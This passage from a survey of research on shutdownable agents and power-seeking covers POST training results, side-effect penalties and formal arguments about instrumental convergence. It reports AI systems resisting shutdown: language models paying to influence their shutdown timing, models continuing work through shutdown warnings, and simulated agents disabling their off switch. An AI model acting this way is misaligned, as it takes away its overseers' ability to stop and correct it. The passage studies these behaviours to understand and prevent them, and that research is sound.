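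Each of these agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. The agents' neutrality was about 0.75 and 0.77 with two standard training algorithms, against 0 for ordinary training. Their usefulness was 0.74, against 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary training, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

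The same project trained language models with 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asks the model when it should be shut down and whether to deliver stronger or weaker work. On new kinds of task, the trained models varied the shutdown time and almost always delivered the stronger work.

A harder test asks whether the models will pay to influence their shutdown, a choice that never came up in training. In one prompt, a model has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown, which would give its work a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown, which would give it a 9. It can spend time on changing the odds to 25 and 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. Paying raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 and lowers the score at both lengths, so Neutrality forbids it. A second version of the test used prompts where paying raises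 the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the share of answers in which each model paid:

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
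| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training for POST made all four models less willing to accept a lower score in order to influence shutdown. Added randomness alone can't explain this, since it would push every rate towards 50 per cent, and two rates fell below that. When influencing shutdown improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other, the trained models still influenced it in at least 95 per cent of answers.

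However, under Neutrality an agent never pays, and on the main test every model paid in at least about two thirds of its answers. The models also paid less often when the gain was small, although a neutral agent would ignore the size of the gain. They behave more like agents that give a longer life somewhat less weight than like agents that give it no weight.

An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported stronger results, with training cutting the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The researchers later found that some of the results were partly due to the order of the options. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and having the models reason before answering.

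### Objections to POST agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he shouldn't pay because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he would rather have kept the money. His mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that pressing a button could give it more time to collect coins.

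Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, with a driver who refuses to pay a shady character 10 dollars to protect the car. Refusing is foolish because the driver would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the money and lose it. A POST agent has no matching preference for a longer life, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's main concern is performance, and his objection holds there. If the extra time gives access to a thousand more coins, an agent trained for POST still presses the button only half the time. This loss doesn't lower its usefulness score, which compares the agent only with what was possible at the length it chose.

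Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence is thin. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working through a shutdown warning at least 88 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

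Thornley also discusses cases where even a neutral agent might resist shutdown. An agent could take surviving an attempt to resist as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect to make 10 paperclips if it resists and shutdown comes late, against 3 if it allows shutdown. Resisting is better if shutdown comes late but worse if it comes early, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. With equal weight on each length, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

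Another case involves advance commitments. Before a coin toss, an agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss favours making money. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's expected earnings from 2.5 to 3.3 dollars if shutdown comes late and leaves them unchanged if it comes early. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot, even though the agent itself would not pay to resist shutdown after the toss. Thornley thinks the problem will be rare because it arises only when an agent can bind itself or another machine beforehand.

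The proposal is meant as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it helps only if developers can instil POST more reliably than the right goals. Thornley expects that they can, because POST is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves this comparison to future work.

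## Side effects and utilities averse to holding resources

An agent can acquire a resource for free and still be worse off. For example, a farmer who fells a forest to make a field may pay no fee and run no risk of failure, but no use of the field can restore the forest.

### The same harvest, with or without the forest

Suppose the farmer's existing fields yield 10 tonnes of wheat, and replacing the forest with a field would add 5 more. If we describe outcomes by the harvest alone, leaving the forest gives the option set {10 tonnes} and felling it gives {10 tonnes, 15 tonnes}, because the farmer can leave the new field unplanted. The second set includes the first, so felling is at least as good as leaving the forest on every utility function.

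Now describe each outcome by both the harvest and the state of the forest:

| Decision | Outcomes the farmer can still bring about |
|---|---|
| Leave the forest | 10 tonnes with the forest |
| Fell the forest | 10 tonnes without the forest, or 15 tonnes without the forest |

The two rows share no outcome. Randomising doesn't help, because a standing forest has zero probability in every lottery available after felling. So inclusion now fails, although only the description has changed. If utility is the number of tonnes plus 8 for a standing forest, leaving the forest has a utility of 18 and felling it has a utility of at most 15.

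Some utility functions that value the forest still rank felling it above leaving it. If a function adds only 3 for the forest, leaving it is worth 13 and felling it is worth 15, because the 3 lost with the forest is less than the 5 gained by felling it.

How finely we should describe outcomes depends on the admissible set. If all the farmer's utility functions ignore the forest, we can treat the two outcomes of 10 tonnes as one, and inclusion holds again. If even one function takes the forest into account, merging the outcomes misrepresents that function.

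### When outcomes record what the agent did

An outcome can also include the agent's own act, in which case different acts never share an outcome. Gallow calls such decisions "grand-world" and those in which different acts can share an outcome "small-world", adapting the terms from the statistician Leonard Savage.

Gallow's Proposition 2 is that for any available act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act more rational than every alternative. The proof uses a utility function that assigns a number x to every world in which the agent performs the act and a smaller number y to every other world. The act then has expected utility x, and each alternative has expected utility y. Any such pair of numbers will do, so there are infinitely many functions of this kind.

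This result is stronger than Proposition 1, which compares only two acts at a time. It also reverses the earlier conclusion about Sia's choice between one uncertain act and a set of acts that each guarantee a particular outcome. If worlds include the choice itself, Sia might prefer not to know what the future holds, and so prefer the uncertain act to all the others.

In the same way, some utility function makes it uniquely best for the council to decline the neighbour's free land and build a clinic. It assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, including one where the council accepts the land and builds the same clinic. Another function makes accepting the land uniquely best, so the proposition isn't an argument against acquiring resources. Gallow describes it as a warm-up exercise that does not count against claims about what agents are likely to do.

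Even unlimited power would not restore inclusion. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and admits that such power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. A farmer who has felled the forest could perhaps grow an identical one, but could not bring about the outcome in which nobody felled the original.

### When other people react

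Acquiring a resource can also change what other people do, though it doesn't have to, because one person's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping by suggesting it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, since I can get my way only if you can't stop me. Other people then have a reason to respond to my gains by competing with me, restricting me or robbing me.

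*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, showed that an option can harm its owner even if the owner never uses it, and even if the owner gains by using it. *Against the Right to Die*, a philosophical essay on euthanasia, discusses this result along with an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in which a night cashier would rather not be able to open the safe because that ability attracts robbers.

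We can turn the example into a small game. The manager offers the cashier the code to the safe. With the code, the cashier could lock up the takings and go home early. A robber finds out whether the cashier has the code and then decides whether to come. If the robber comes and the cashier has the code, the cashier chooses whether to open the safe or refuse.

| Situation | Cashier's utility | Robber's utility |
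|---|---|---|
| No code, robber stays away | 10 | 0 |
| No code, robber comes | 2 | −1 |
| Code, robber stays away | 11 | 0 |
| Code, robber comes, cashier opens the safe | 4 | 5 |
| Code, robber comes, cashier refuses | 0 | −1 |

We solve the game from the end. At gunpoint, a cashier with the code opens the safe, because opening it yields 4 and refusing yields 0. The robber expects this and comes, because coming yields 5 and staying away yields 0. If the cashier doesn't have the code, the robber would lose by coming and so stays away. The cashier therefore gets 4 with the code and 10 without it.

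With the robber's behaviour held fixed, the code raises the cashier's utility from 10 to 11 if the robber stays away, and from 2 to 4 if the robber comes. But the robber's behaviour depends on whether the cashier has the code. The cashier can still do everything they could do before, including leaving the safe shut, but leaving it shut no longer leads to a quiet night. Inclusion fails here because it concerns lotteries over outcomes, not acts.

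If the robber learns about the code with probability q, and otherwise assumes that the cashier doesn't have it, accepting the code is worth 4q + 11(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is below 1/7. The cashier could also plan never to open the safe under threat. If the robber were sure that the cashier would stick to this plan, the robber would stay away and the plan would be worth 11. But a robber who doubted this might come, and the cashier would then have to choose 0 over 4 to stick to the plan. The usual argument that a good plan never calls for a bad choice later doesn't apply, because the plan affects whether the robber comes.

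An offer can make a person worse off even if they are free to decline it. Someone invited to dinner, for example, can no longer be absent without having refused. *Against the Right to Die* points out that a person may sensibly accept an invitation and still wish they had never received it. The maximality rule can miss this loss because the loss is already present in both branches of the tree when the agent compares accepting with declining. Asking first whether the person would like an invitation usually causes the same problem.

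Rivalry can also use up the resources that people are competing for. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each divide an endowment between arms and production. They share what they produce in proportion to their arms, or equally if neither has any. Suppose each starts with 100. If neither arms, each gets 100. If only one can arm, that player can buy a small quantity of arms and take nearly 200. If both can arm, the only equilibrium is for each to spend 50 on arms, which leaves 100 to share, or 50 each. The ability to arm therefore nearly doubles a player's income if the rival can't arm, but halves it if the rival gains the same ability in response.

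Whether having more resources provokes a harmful reaction depends on the game. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) studies a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide fixed budgets among several contests. There, a player never benefits from publicly discarding part of its budget before the contests begin, but it can benefit from surrendering part of the prize it is fighting over.

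Players can sometimes escape harmful competition by giving things up together. In *Disarmament Games with Resources*, Deng and Conitzer model players who give up resources and lose every strategy that uses any of them. If players can give up fractions of a resource, they can reach all the desirable outcomes. If resources come only in whole units, several versions of the problem of reaching a desirable outcome are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes in its analysis of disarmament that a player's announcement is credible, so everyone plays the game without the discarded options. Similarly, destroying the code restores the cashier's quiet night only if the robber knows about it before deciding whether to come.

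### Three aversions and free disposal

Some agents dislike having a resource even if it changes nothing else. Suppose a local firm offers a judge a painting. The judge might dislike ending up with it, perhaps because there is nowhere to hang it. The judge might instead want never to have owned a gift from someone who could appear in court. Or the judge might object to the act of acquiring it, because a judge shouldn't ask for or accept gifts. The following histories separate these aversions:

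| History | Ends with the painting | Has ever held it | Acted to acquire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | No | No | No |
| Accepts and keeps it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts and gives it away | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finds it left on the desk and gives it away | No | Yes | No |
| Asks for it and the firm refuses | No | No | Yes |

Free disposal helps a judge who only minds ending up with the painting, since accepting it and giving it away is then as good as declining. It doesn't help a judge who minds ever having held the painting, or one who minds the act of acquiring it, because nothing they do later can undo either.

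The last two aversions also differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a request for the painting succeeds half the time. Making the request lowers expected utility by 1 if the function subtracts 2 for ever holding the painting, but by 2 if it subtracts 2 for asking, because that penalty applies even when the firm refuses.

### One averse function among several

Suppose a tobacco company offers money to a hospice with three admissible utility functions. u₁ measures patient care and u₂ measures support for families. u₃ is the average of the two, minus 2 if the hospice has ever held tobacco money. Spending the money would raise both care and support by 1.

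| Plan | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the money | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accept and spend it | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Accept and return it | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Spending the money adds 1 to u₃ as well, but the penalty subtracts 2, so the best attainable value on u₃ falls from 4 to 3. Accepting and spending is better than declining on u₁ and u₂ but worse on u₃, so neither plan dominates the other, and the maximality rule permits both. On all three functions, accepting and then returning the money is worse than accepting and spending it, so the rule forbids returning it even if the hospice regrets accepting.

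Declining was also permissible for the person with the coin that buys apples or books, but a coin toss between the two purchases dominated it. Here, randomising between accepting and declining doesn't dominate declining. Accepting with probability one half is worth 4.5 on u₁ and u₂ but only 3.5 on u₃. E-admissibility also permits declining, because declining is the best plan on u₃.

The aversion has to outweigh the gain. If u₃ subtracted only 0.5, accepting and spending would be worth (5, 5, 4.5), and the rule would require the hospice to accept.

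### Requiring and forbidding

Once the aversion outweighs the gain, making it stronger doesn't change what the rule permits. If u₃ subtracted 1,000 instead of 2, accepting and spending the money would be worth −995 on that function, but it would still be better than declining on u₁ and u₂, so the rule would still permit it. One averse function can make declining permissible, but acquiring remains permissible as long as another function favours it.

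The maximality rule forbids acquiring resources only if, for each plan that acquires them, there is a single declining plan that is better on every function. If all three of the hospice's functions subtracted 2, accepting and spending would be worth (3, 3, 3) against (4, 4, 4) for declining, and the hospice would have to decline. The cashier is in a similar position if every function that matters to them ranks the quiet night above the robbery.

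The maximality rule can permit an acquisition even when every admissible function favours declining it, if each function favours a different plan for declining. Suppose someone already has the coin that buys three apples or three books, and a shopkeeper offers to swap it for a hamper containing one apple and one book. Accepting lowers the best attainable value from 3 to 1 on both functions. But the hamper is worth (1, 1), and keeping the coin leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3), neither of which dominates it. The rule therefore permits the swap. If the person can choose between the two purchases at random with equal probability, keeping the coin can be worth (1.5, 1.5), which dominates the hamper, so the rule forbids the swap.

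The maximality rule treats acquiring and declining resources alike. It requires or prohibits acquiring them only when all admissible utility functions agree, so a single function that favours acquiring can prevent a prohibition, and a single averse function can prevent a requirement.

### Are averse functions contrived?

Few people have goals like the function in the proof of Proposition 2, which assigns one utility to a chosen act and another to everything else. Someone who thinks that agents must acquire useful resources may therefore object, with some force, that this function is contrived and should be excluded. But other averse functions are less contrived. Charities turn down money from companies they disapprove of, and judges turn down gifts that they could easily give away. The function that assigns value to the forest isn't strange either, and it doesn't concern the farmer's own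 acts.

A more principled restriction would admit only utility functions that depend on the final state of the world, not on how it came about. This excludes aversions to acquiring a resource or to ever having held it. It also excludes a love of acquiring things for its own sake, so it doesn't only remove preferences against acquisition. It would suit an agent that cares only about how things end up.

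However, this exclusion rarely restores inclusion. The missing forest and the money the robber took are both part of the final state. Holding a resource also tends to leave traces, such as a tax record or a donor who expects gratitude, and a function of the final state may depend on these. If discarding the resource removes every trace, the agent has free disposal anyway.

A coarse description of outcomes can exclude the same utility functions even if no one has argued for excluding them. Gallow notes that many formal investigations of instrumental convergence start by assuming small-world decisions. The same assumption is made in the council's tree, where a clinic built with the neighbour's land and a clinic built without it count as one outcome. The modeller then needs a reason to think the agent doesn't care about the difference.

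Tarsney discusses agents that have preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. If such preferences are possible, he thinks, we can't be certain that an agent will acquire even a resource that improves its prospects in every direction, because its aversion might be arbitrarily strong. Weaker claims about what a random agent is likely to do may still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is natural to suppose that it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Tarsney leaves a full treatment to future work.

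That argument concerns an observer's uncertainty about a single utility function, and it doesn't carry over to an agent that has several. Suppose the hospice has a fourth function, which adds 2 for having held tobacco money. Accepting and spending is then worth (5, 5, 3, 7) and declining is worth (4, 4, 4, 4). Declining remains permissible, because the attraction in the fourth function doesn't cancel the aversion in the third. Excluding the averse function would require showing that it doesn't represent the hospice's preferences. For example, the trustees might say on reflection that they have no objection to the money.

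### Penalties for side effects

Some AI researchers try to create aversions like these on purpose. For example, they want a robot to cross a room without breaking a vase, but they can't list everything else it might break. One approach is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward, and to make the penalty larger the more the robot affects its surroundings.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent compares the best value it could attain after an act with the best it could attain after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, with gains counted as well as losses, and the designer then scales it. In a single choice like the council's, the unscaled penalty is the sum of |u(A) − u(D)|.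 With u₁ and u₂ as the auxiliary functions, the neighbour's free land has a penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, and the free planning lawyer has a penalty of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The more a resource helps with the auxiliary goals, the larger its penalty. (Adding these numbers requires a common scale, which the council's own preferences lack, but here the designer chooses the scale.)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops relative reachability, a measure that counts only losses by averaging the reduction in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. The council incurs no penalty for accepting the free land, because it can still build everything it could build before. Felling the forest is penalized, because the farmer can no longer reach any state in which the forest stands.

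With shutdown in mind, Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off can attain more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found this in an experiment that compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalised for all changes in attainable value or reachability did not. But penalising gains can also discourage changes that people want.

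The choice of baseline affects which kind of aversion the agent has. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty continues for as long as the difference lasts, much like an aversion to having a resource. The agent can end the penalty by undoing what it did. In one test, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and some then put it back on the belt, where it would break. If the agent compares each act with doing nothing at that moment, it incurs the penalty once, as with an aversion to acquiring a resource, and has no incentive to put the vase back.

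These methods worked fairly well in small simulations. In one test by Turner and colleagues, five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect. However, a version that looked only one step ahead still disabled its off switch, because most of the effect came later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random auxiliary function let an agent complete its task in larger simulated environments while avoiding many side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe a recent method derived from this one. Their version replaces attainable values with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent runs.

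All of these methods change the single utility function the agent maximises, so a large enough penalty can make the agent decline a resource. An agent with several admissible functions would be required to decline only if every function included such a penalty. Adding one penalised function to the set would make declining permissible but not required, as with the hospice.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe several remaining problems. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway. An agent should also sometimes undo its effects. For example, an agent that leaves the house to go shopping should close the front door so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. An agent that compares each act with doing nothing at that moment is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the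 door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a baseline that allows this kind of correction without also encouraging the agent to undo its task.

They also discuss environments where small acts have large and unpredictable effects. Almost any act then has a large penalty, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting at all or is too weak to prevent harm. Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat, but an advanced system may change how it represents the world. Grand-world descriptions are an extreme case of this problem. If every state included a full record of the agent's acts, any act would make unreachable every state the agent could have reached by doing nothing. Relative reachability would then penalize taking a single step as much as felling a forest.

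## "Every utility function" compared with "most utility functions"

An averse utility function can make declining a resource permissible for an agent that has it in its set, however rare that function is. Someone predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do can nearly ignore that function, because the agent probably has a different one. Most arguments about AI and power are predictions of this kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom did much to popularise, holds that a wide range of final goals favour survival, resources and other all-purpose means. Researchers often sharpen this to "most goals", which is still weaker than agreement by every utility function. The sharpened claim is also about what an observer should expect an agent to do, rather than what the agent may do.

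For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so "most" needs a definition. Researchers have defined it either by comparing each function with its own relabellings or by drawing utilities at random.

### Counting relabelled utility functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took the first approach. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. In a simplified version, the player can go left, where a ghost kills it at once, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

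| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The six rows form an orbit, the set of all relabellings of one utility function. By Turner and colleagues' definition, going right is better than going left for most utility functions if every orbit contains at least as many functions for which right is better as functions for which left is better.

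The proof relies on swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry. If going left is best for a utility function, going right is best for the swapped function. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so going right is best for at least as many functions as going left. The argument works whenever the options on the right include a relabelled copy of the options on the left.

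Swapping the ghost with the apple gives a second set of rows in which right wins, so right wins twice as often as left. Turner and colleagues asked whether more copies always strengthen the tendency, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that they do. If one side contains n separate copies of the other, it wins under at least n times as many relabellings.

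The agent doesn't have to maximise utility for this to hold. An agent that minimises utility also dies in only two of the six rows. One that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two rows where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. But each of these rules takes a single utility function as input, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a set of utility functions.

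Being optimal under most relabellings is also different from leading to more power. Turner and colleagues measure power as the best attainable value, averaged over many reward functions. In one of their examples, rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. One act leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, so seeking more power is suboptimal for most of these reward functions.

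### Gallow's random desires

Gallow instead draws Sia's desires at random. Each possible world's utility is independent of the others and symmetrically distributed around the same average.

Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse (Proposition 3). This is because reflecting every utility around the average, so that 3 above becomes 3 below, gives an equally likely utility function that ranks the two acts in the opposite order. So if accepting and declining a resource each lead to a single fixed lottery, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

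With three or more acts, the odds of Sia choosing each act can differ. Proposition 4 covers grand-world decisions, in which different acts never share an outcome, and adds the assumption that all the utilities follow the same normal distribution. Sia is then more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance. A gamble's expected utility averages several independent utilities and so tends to be middling, whereas a certain outcome is more often very good or very bad. When the certain outcome is very bad, Sia loses nothing, because it chooses another act. If Sia can have one outcome for certain or either of two fair coin tosses, with five different outcomes in all, it picks the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each toss about 32 per cent.

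In a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5). This lower bound is 1/4 for three acts and 1/8 for four. The act has higher expected utility than each of the other n − 1 acts with probability 1/2. If it exceeds one, it is more likely to exceed the next, because exceeding the first suggests that its expected utility is high.

This lower bound no longer holds when different acts can share outcomes. If outcomes record only which building goes up, a random agent accepts the free planning lawyer with probability 1. If they also record what the council did, its three applications with the lawyer and three without are six acts with separate outcomes. The council then chooses each with probability at least 1/32, so it declines the lawyer with probability at least 3/32, or about 9 per cent.

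Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one. Sia takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If all ten utilities have the same distribution, Sia waits with probability 9/10.

The same mechanism often favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only one. If the utilities of all three outcomes have the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3, even if it cares which desires it has.

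Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards power or survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that compares whole plans will probably play. One act can also be more likely than another even if both are unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

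### Relabelled option sets

Tarsney's random agent has a utility function that only has to meet the conditions behind his first two propositions, including that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the odds unchanged. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent or that high and low ones are equally common. His next two propositions apply when A contains a relabelled copy of D but not D itself.

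By Proposition 3, such an agent is at least as likely to acquire as to decline. Relabelling an option set doesn't change the odds of choosing it, and adding options to it can't lower its best attainable value. But strictly more options need not make acquiring strictly more likely. Tarsney's counterexample, applied to the council's buildings, gives these probabilities:

| Lottery | Clinic | Hall | Library |
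|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Acquire, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Acquire, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the clinic and the hall turns the first row into the second, so acquiring offers a copy of what declining offers, plus one more option. But the library's probability is the same in every row, so the agent declines if it prefers the clinic to the hall and acquires if it prefers the hall. The two preferences are equally likely.

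If the relabelled copy lies in the interior of A, as Proposition 4 requires, acquiring is strictly more likely than declining, though not certain. Suppose declining gives the clinic an 80 per cent chance and the other two buildings 10 per cent each, while acquiring lets the council choose any lottery that gives the library at least 50 per cent. Swapping the clinic and the library in the declining lottery puts it in the interior of the set available after acquiring. If utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, 62.5 per cent of agents acquire. An agent that ranks the clinic first, the hall second and the library last always declines.

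### Why no complete ranking by power predicts choice

These relations leave many pairs of option sets unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 rules out any complete ranking that makes a random agent at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two option sets, and strictly more likely when one ranks strictly higher. A numerical measure of power, such as an agent's average ability to bring about an event, would give a complete ranking, so it cannot meet this condition.

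Suppose the council can have one of two powers over the planning authority. With a veto, it removes one building, and the other two get a chance of 1/2 each. With a boost, it gives one building a chance of 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each. Now compare an agent that values two of the buildings at 1 and the third at 0 with an agent that values only one building at 1 and the others at 0:

| Agent | Veto | Boost |
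|---|---|---|
| Pleased by two of the three | 1 | 4/5 |
| Pleased by only one | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it wants to avoid its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers the boost because it wants the best chance of its one good outcome.

Tarsney's conditions don't determine how common each kind of agent is. If nearly all agents are easy to please, a random agent will almost certainly choose the veto, and if nearly all are hard to please, it will almost certainly choose the boost. A complete ranking must place one power at least as high as the other regardless of which population the agent comes from, so the ranking fails for one of the two populations. The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes.

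Stronger assumptions can settle this choice. If the best building has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better when m is above 1/3. With independent, uniform utilities, the probability of this is two thirds. Gallow's assumptions make m as likely to be above 2/3 as below 1/3, so under them, too, the veto is at least as likely as the boost to be the better option. But they do this by ruling out a population of mostly hard-to-please agents, and it isn't clear that ignorance of an agent's goals justifies that.

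### Absolute and near-absolute power

An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty gets the maximum utility of 1, whether it is easy or hard to please. No utility function ranks another position above this one, so Tarsney's negative result doesn't affect predictions about absolute power.

Expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so near-absolute power is almost as good as absolute power. Suppose an agent can give any building it likes a 98 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. The agent that is hard to please gets an expected utility of 0.98 from this power, compared with 0.5 from the veto, so it gains 0.48 by giving up the veto. The agent that is easy to please gets 0.99, compared with 1 from the veto, so it prefers the veto, but only by 0.01.

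Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will predict more about future AI systems if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, an agent may not seek power if its prospects are already very good or the downsides are large. If even the strongest agents can't come close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, convergence may predict little.

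### An agent that has all the functions at once

The six Pac-Man functions can also describe one agent with unsettled preferences. An observer who thinks the agent has one of the six, each equally likely, gives it a 2/3 chance of surviving. But if all six are in the agent's admissible set, the maximality rule permits it to die, because the cherry and the apple each beat death on only three of the six functions.

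Tossing a coin between the two fruits doesn't help. Averaged over the six functions, every outcome is worth 5, so every lottery is too. A lottery that does better than another on one function must therefore do worse on some other function. The same is true of any admissible set that contains every relabelling of its members. No lottery dominates another, even weakly, so maximality permits all of them. An observer can make a prediction by treating all outcomes alike, but this doesn't require the agent to choose any particular lottery.

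Rare utility functions also affect the two claims differently. Suppose 999 of 1,000 hospices each have a single utility function that favours accepting and spending tobacco money, and the last has only the averse function u₃. An observer who doesn't know which hospice got the offer expects it to accept with probability 99.9 per cent. But if one hospice has all 1,000 functions in its admissible set, it may decline, just as it could with three functions.

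### Whether weighting the functions restores a verdict

The hospice could give each function a weight and maximise the weighted average. Accepting and spending the money is worth (5, 5, 3) on its three functions and declining is worth (4, 4, 4). If u₃ gets weight w, accepting is worth 5 − 2w and declining is worth 4, so the hospice must accept when w is below 1/2.

But that threshold depends on how the hospice scales u₃. Multiplying u₃ by 10 changes none of the hospice's preferences, yet it lowers the threshold to 1/11. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how much patient care the hospice would trade for clean hands, which it had not settled. Once it decides, it has a single utility function and complete preferences, so the smallest bonus breaks any tie.

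Equal weights produce a utility function that assigns 5 to every outcome, so the Pac-Man agent is indifferent between surviving and dying.

Counting votes requires no common scale, and Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as voting. Survival beats death by four votes to two if the cherry and the apple count as one option. If they count separately, each of the three outcomes is best on two functions, and the vote is a tie. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one function ranks the clinic above the hall and the hall above the library, a second ranks them hall, library, clinic, and a third ranks them library, clinic, hall. Then two of the three functions rank the clinic above the hall, two rank the hall above the library, and two rank the library above the clinic.

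A hospice could instead decide only that u₃ gets less than half the weight on the original scale. Every remaining weighted average then favours accepting, so the maximality rule requires the hospice to accept, even if it is still undecided between patient care and support for families. This commits the hospice to less than choosing exact weights would. But it removes u₃ itself from the admissible set, so it needs the same kind of justification as any other exclusion.

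### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that the claim about most goals, even where it holds, doesn't support predictions of catastrophe. Those predictions need the much stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this premise Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and raises three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to support it.

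Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They present the step from there to accumulating resources at everyone else's expense as a conjecture, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Gallow's work makes that step look less secure, since other people's decisions create many of an agent's choices, and a future without humans might offer fewer.

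Tarsney offers a partial reply. He defends only the premise about power, and near-absolute power is closer to what Thorstad asks for than avoiding shutdown is. He also thinks a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that such an agent's goals would be close to random, so he gives no reason to put the chance that high.

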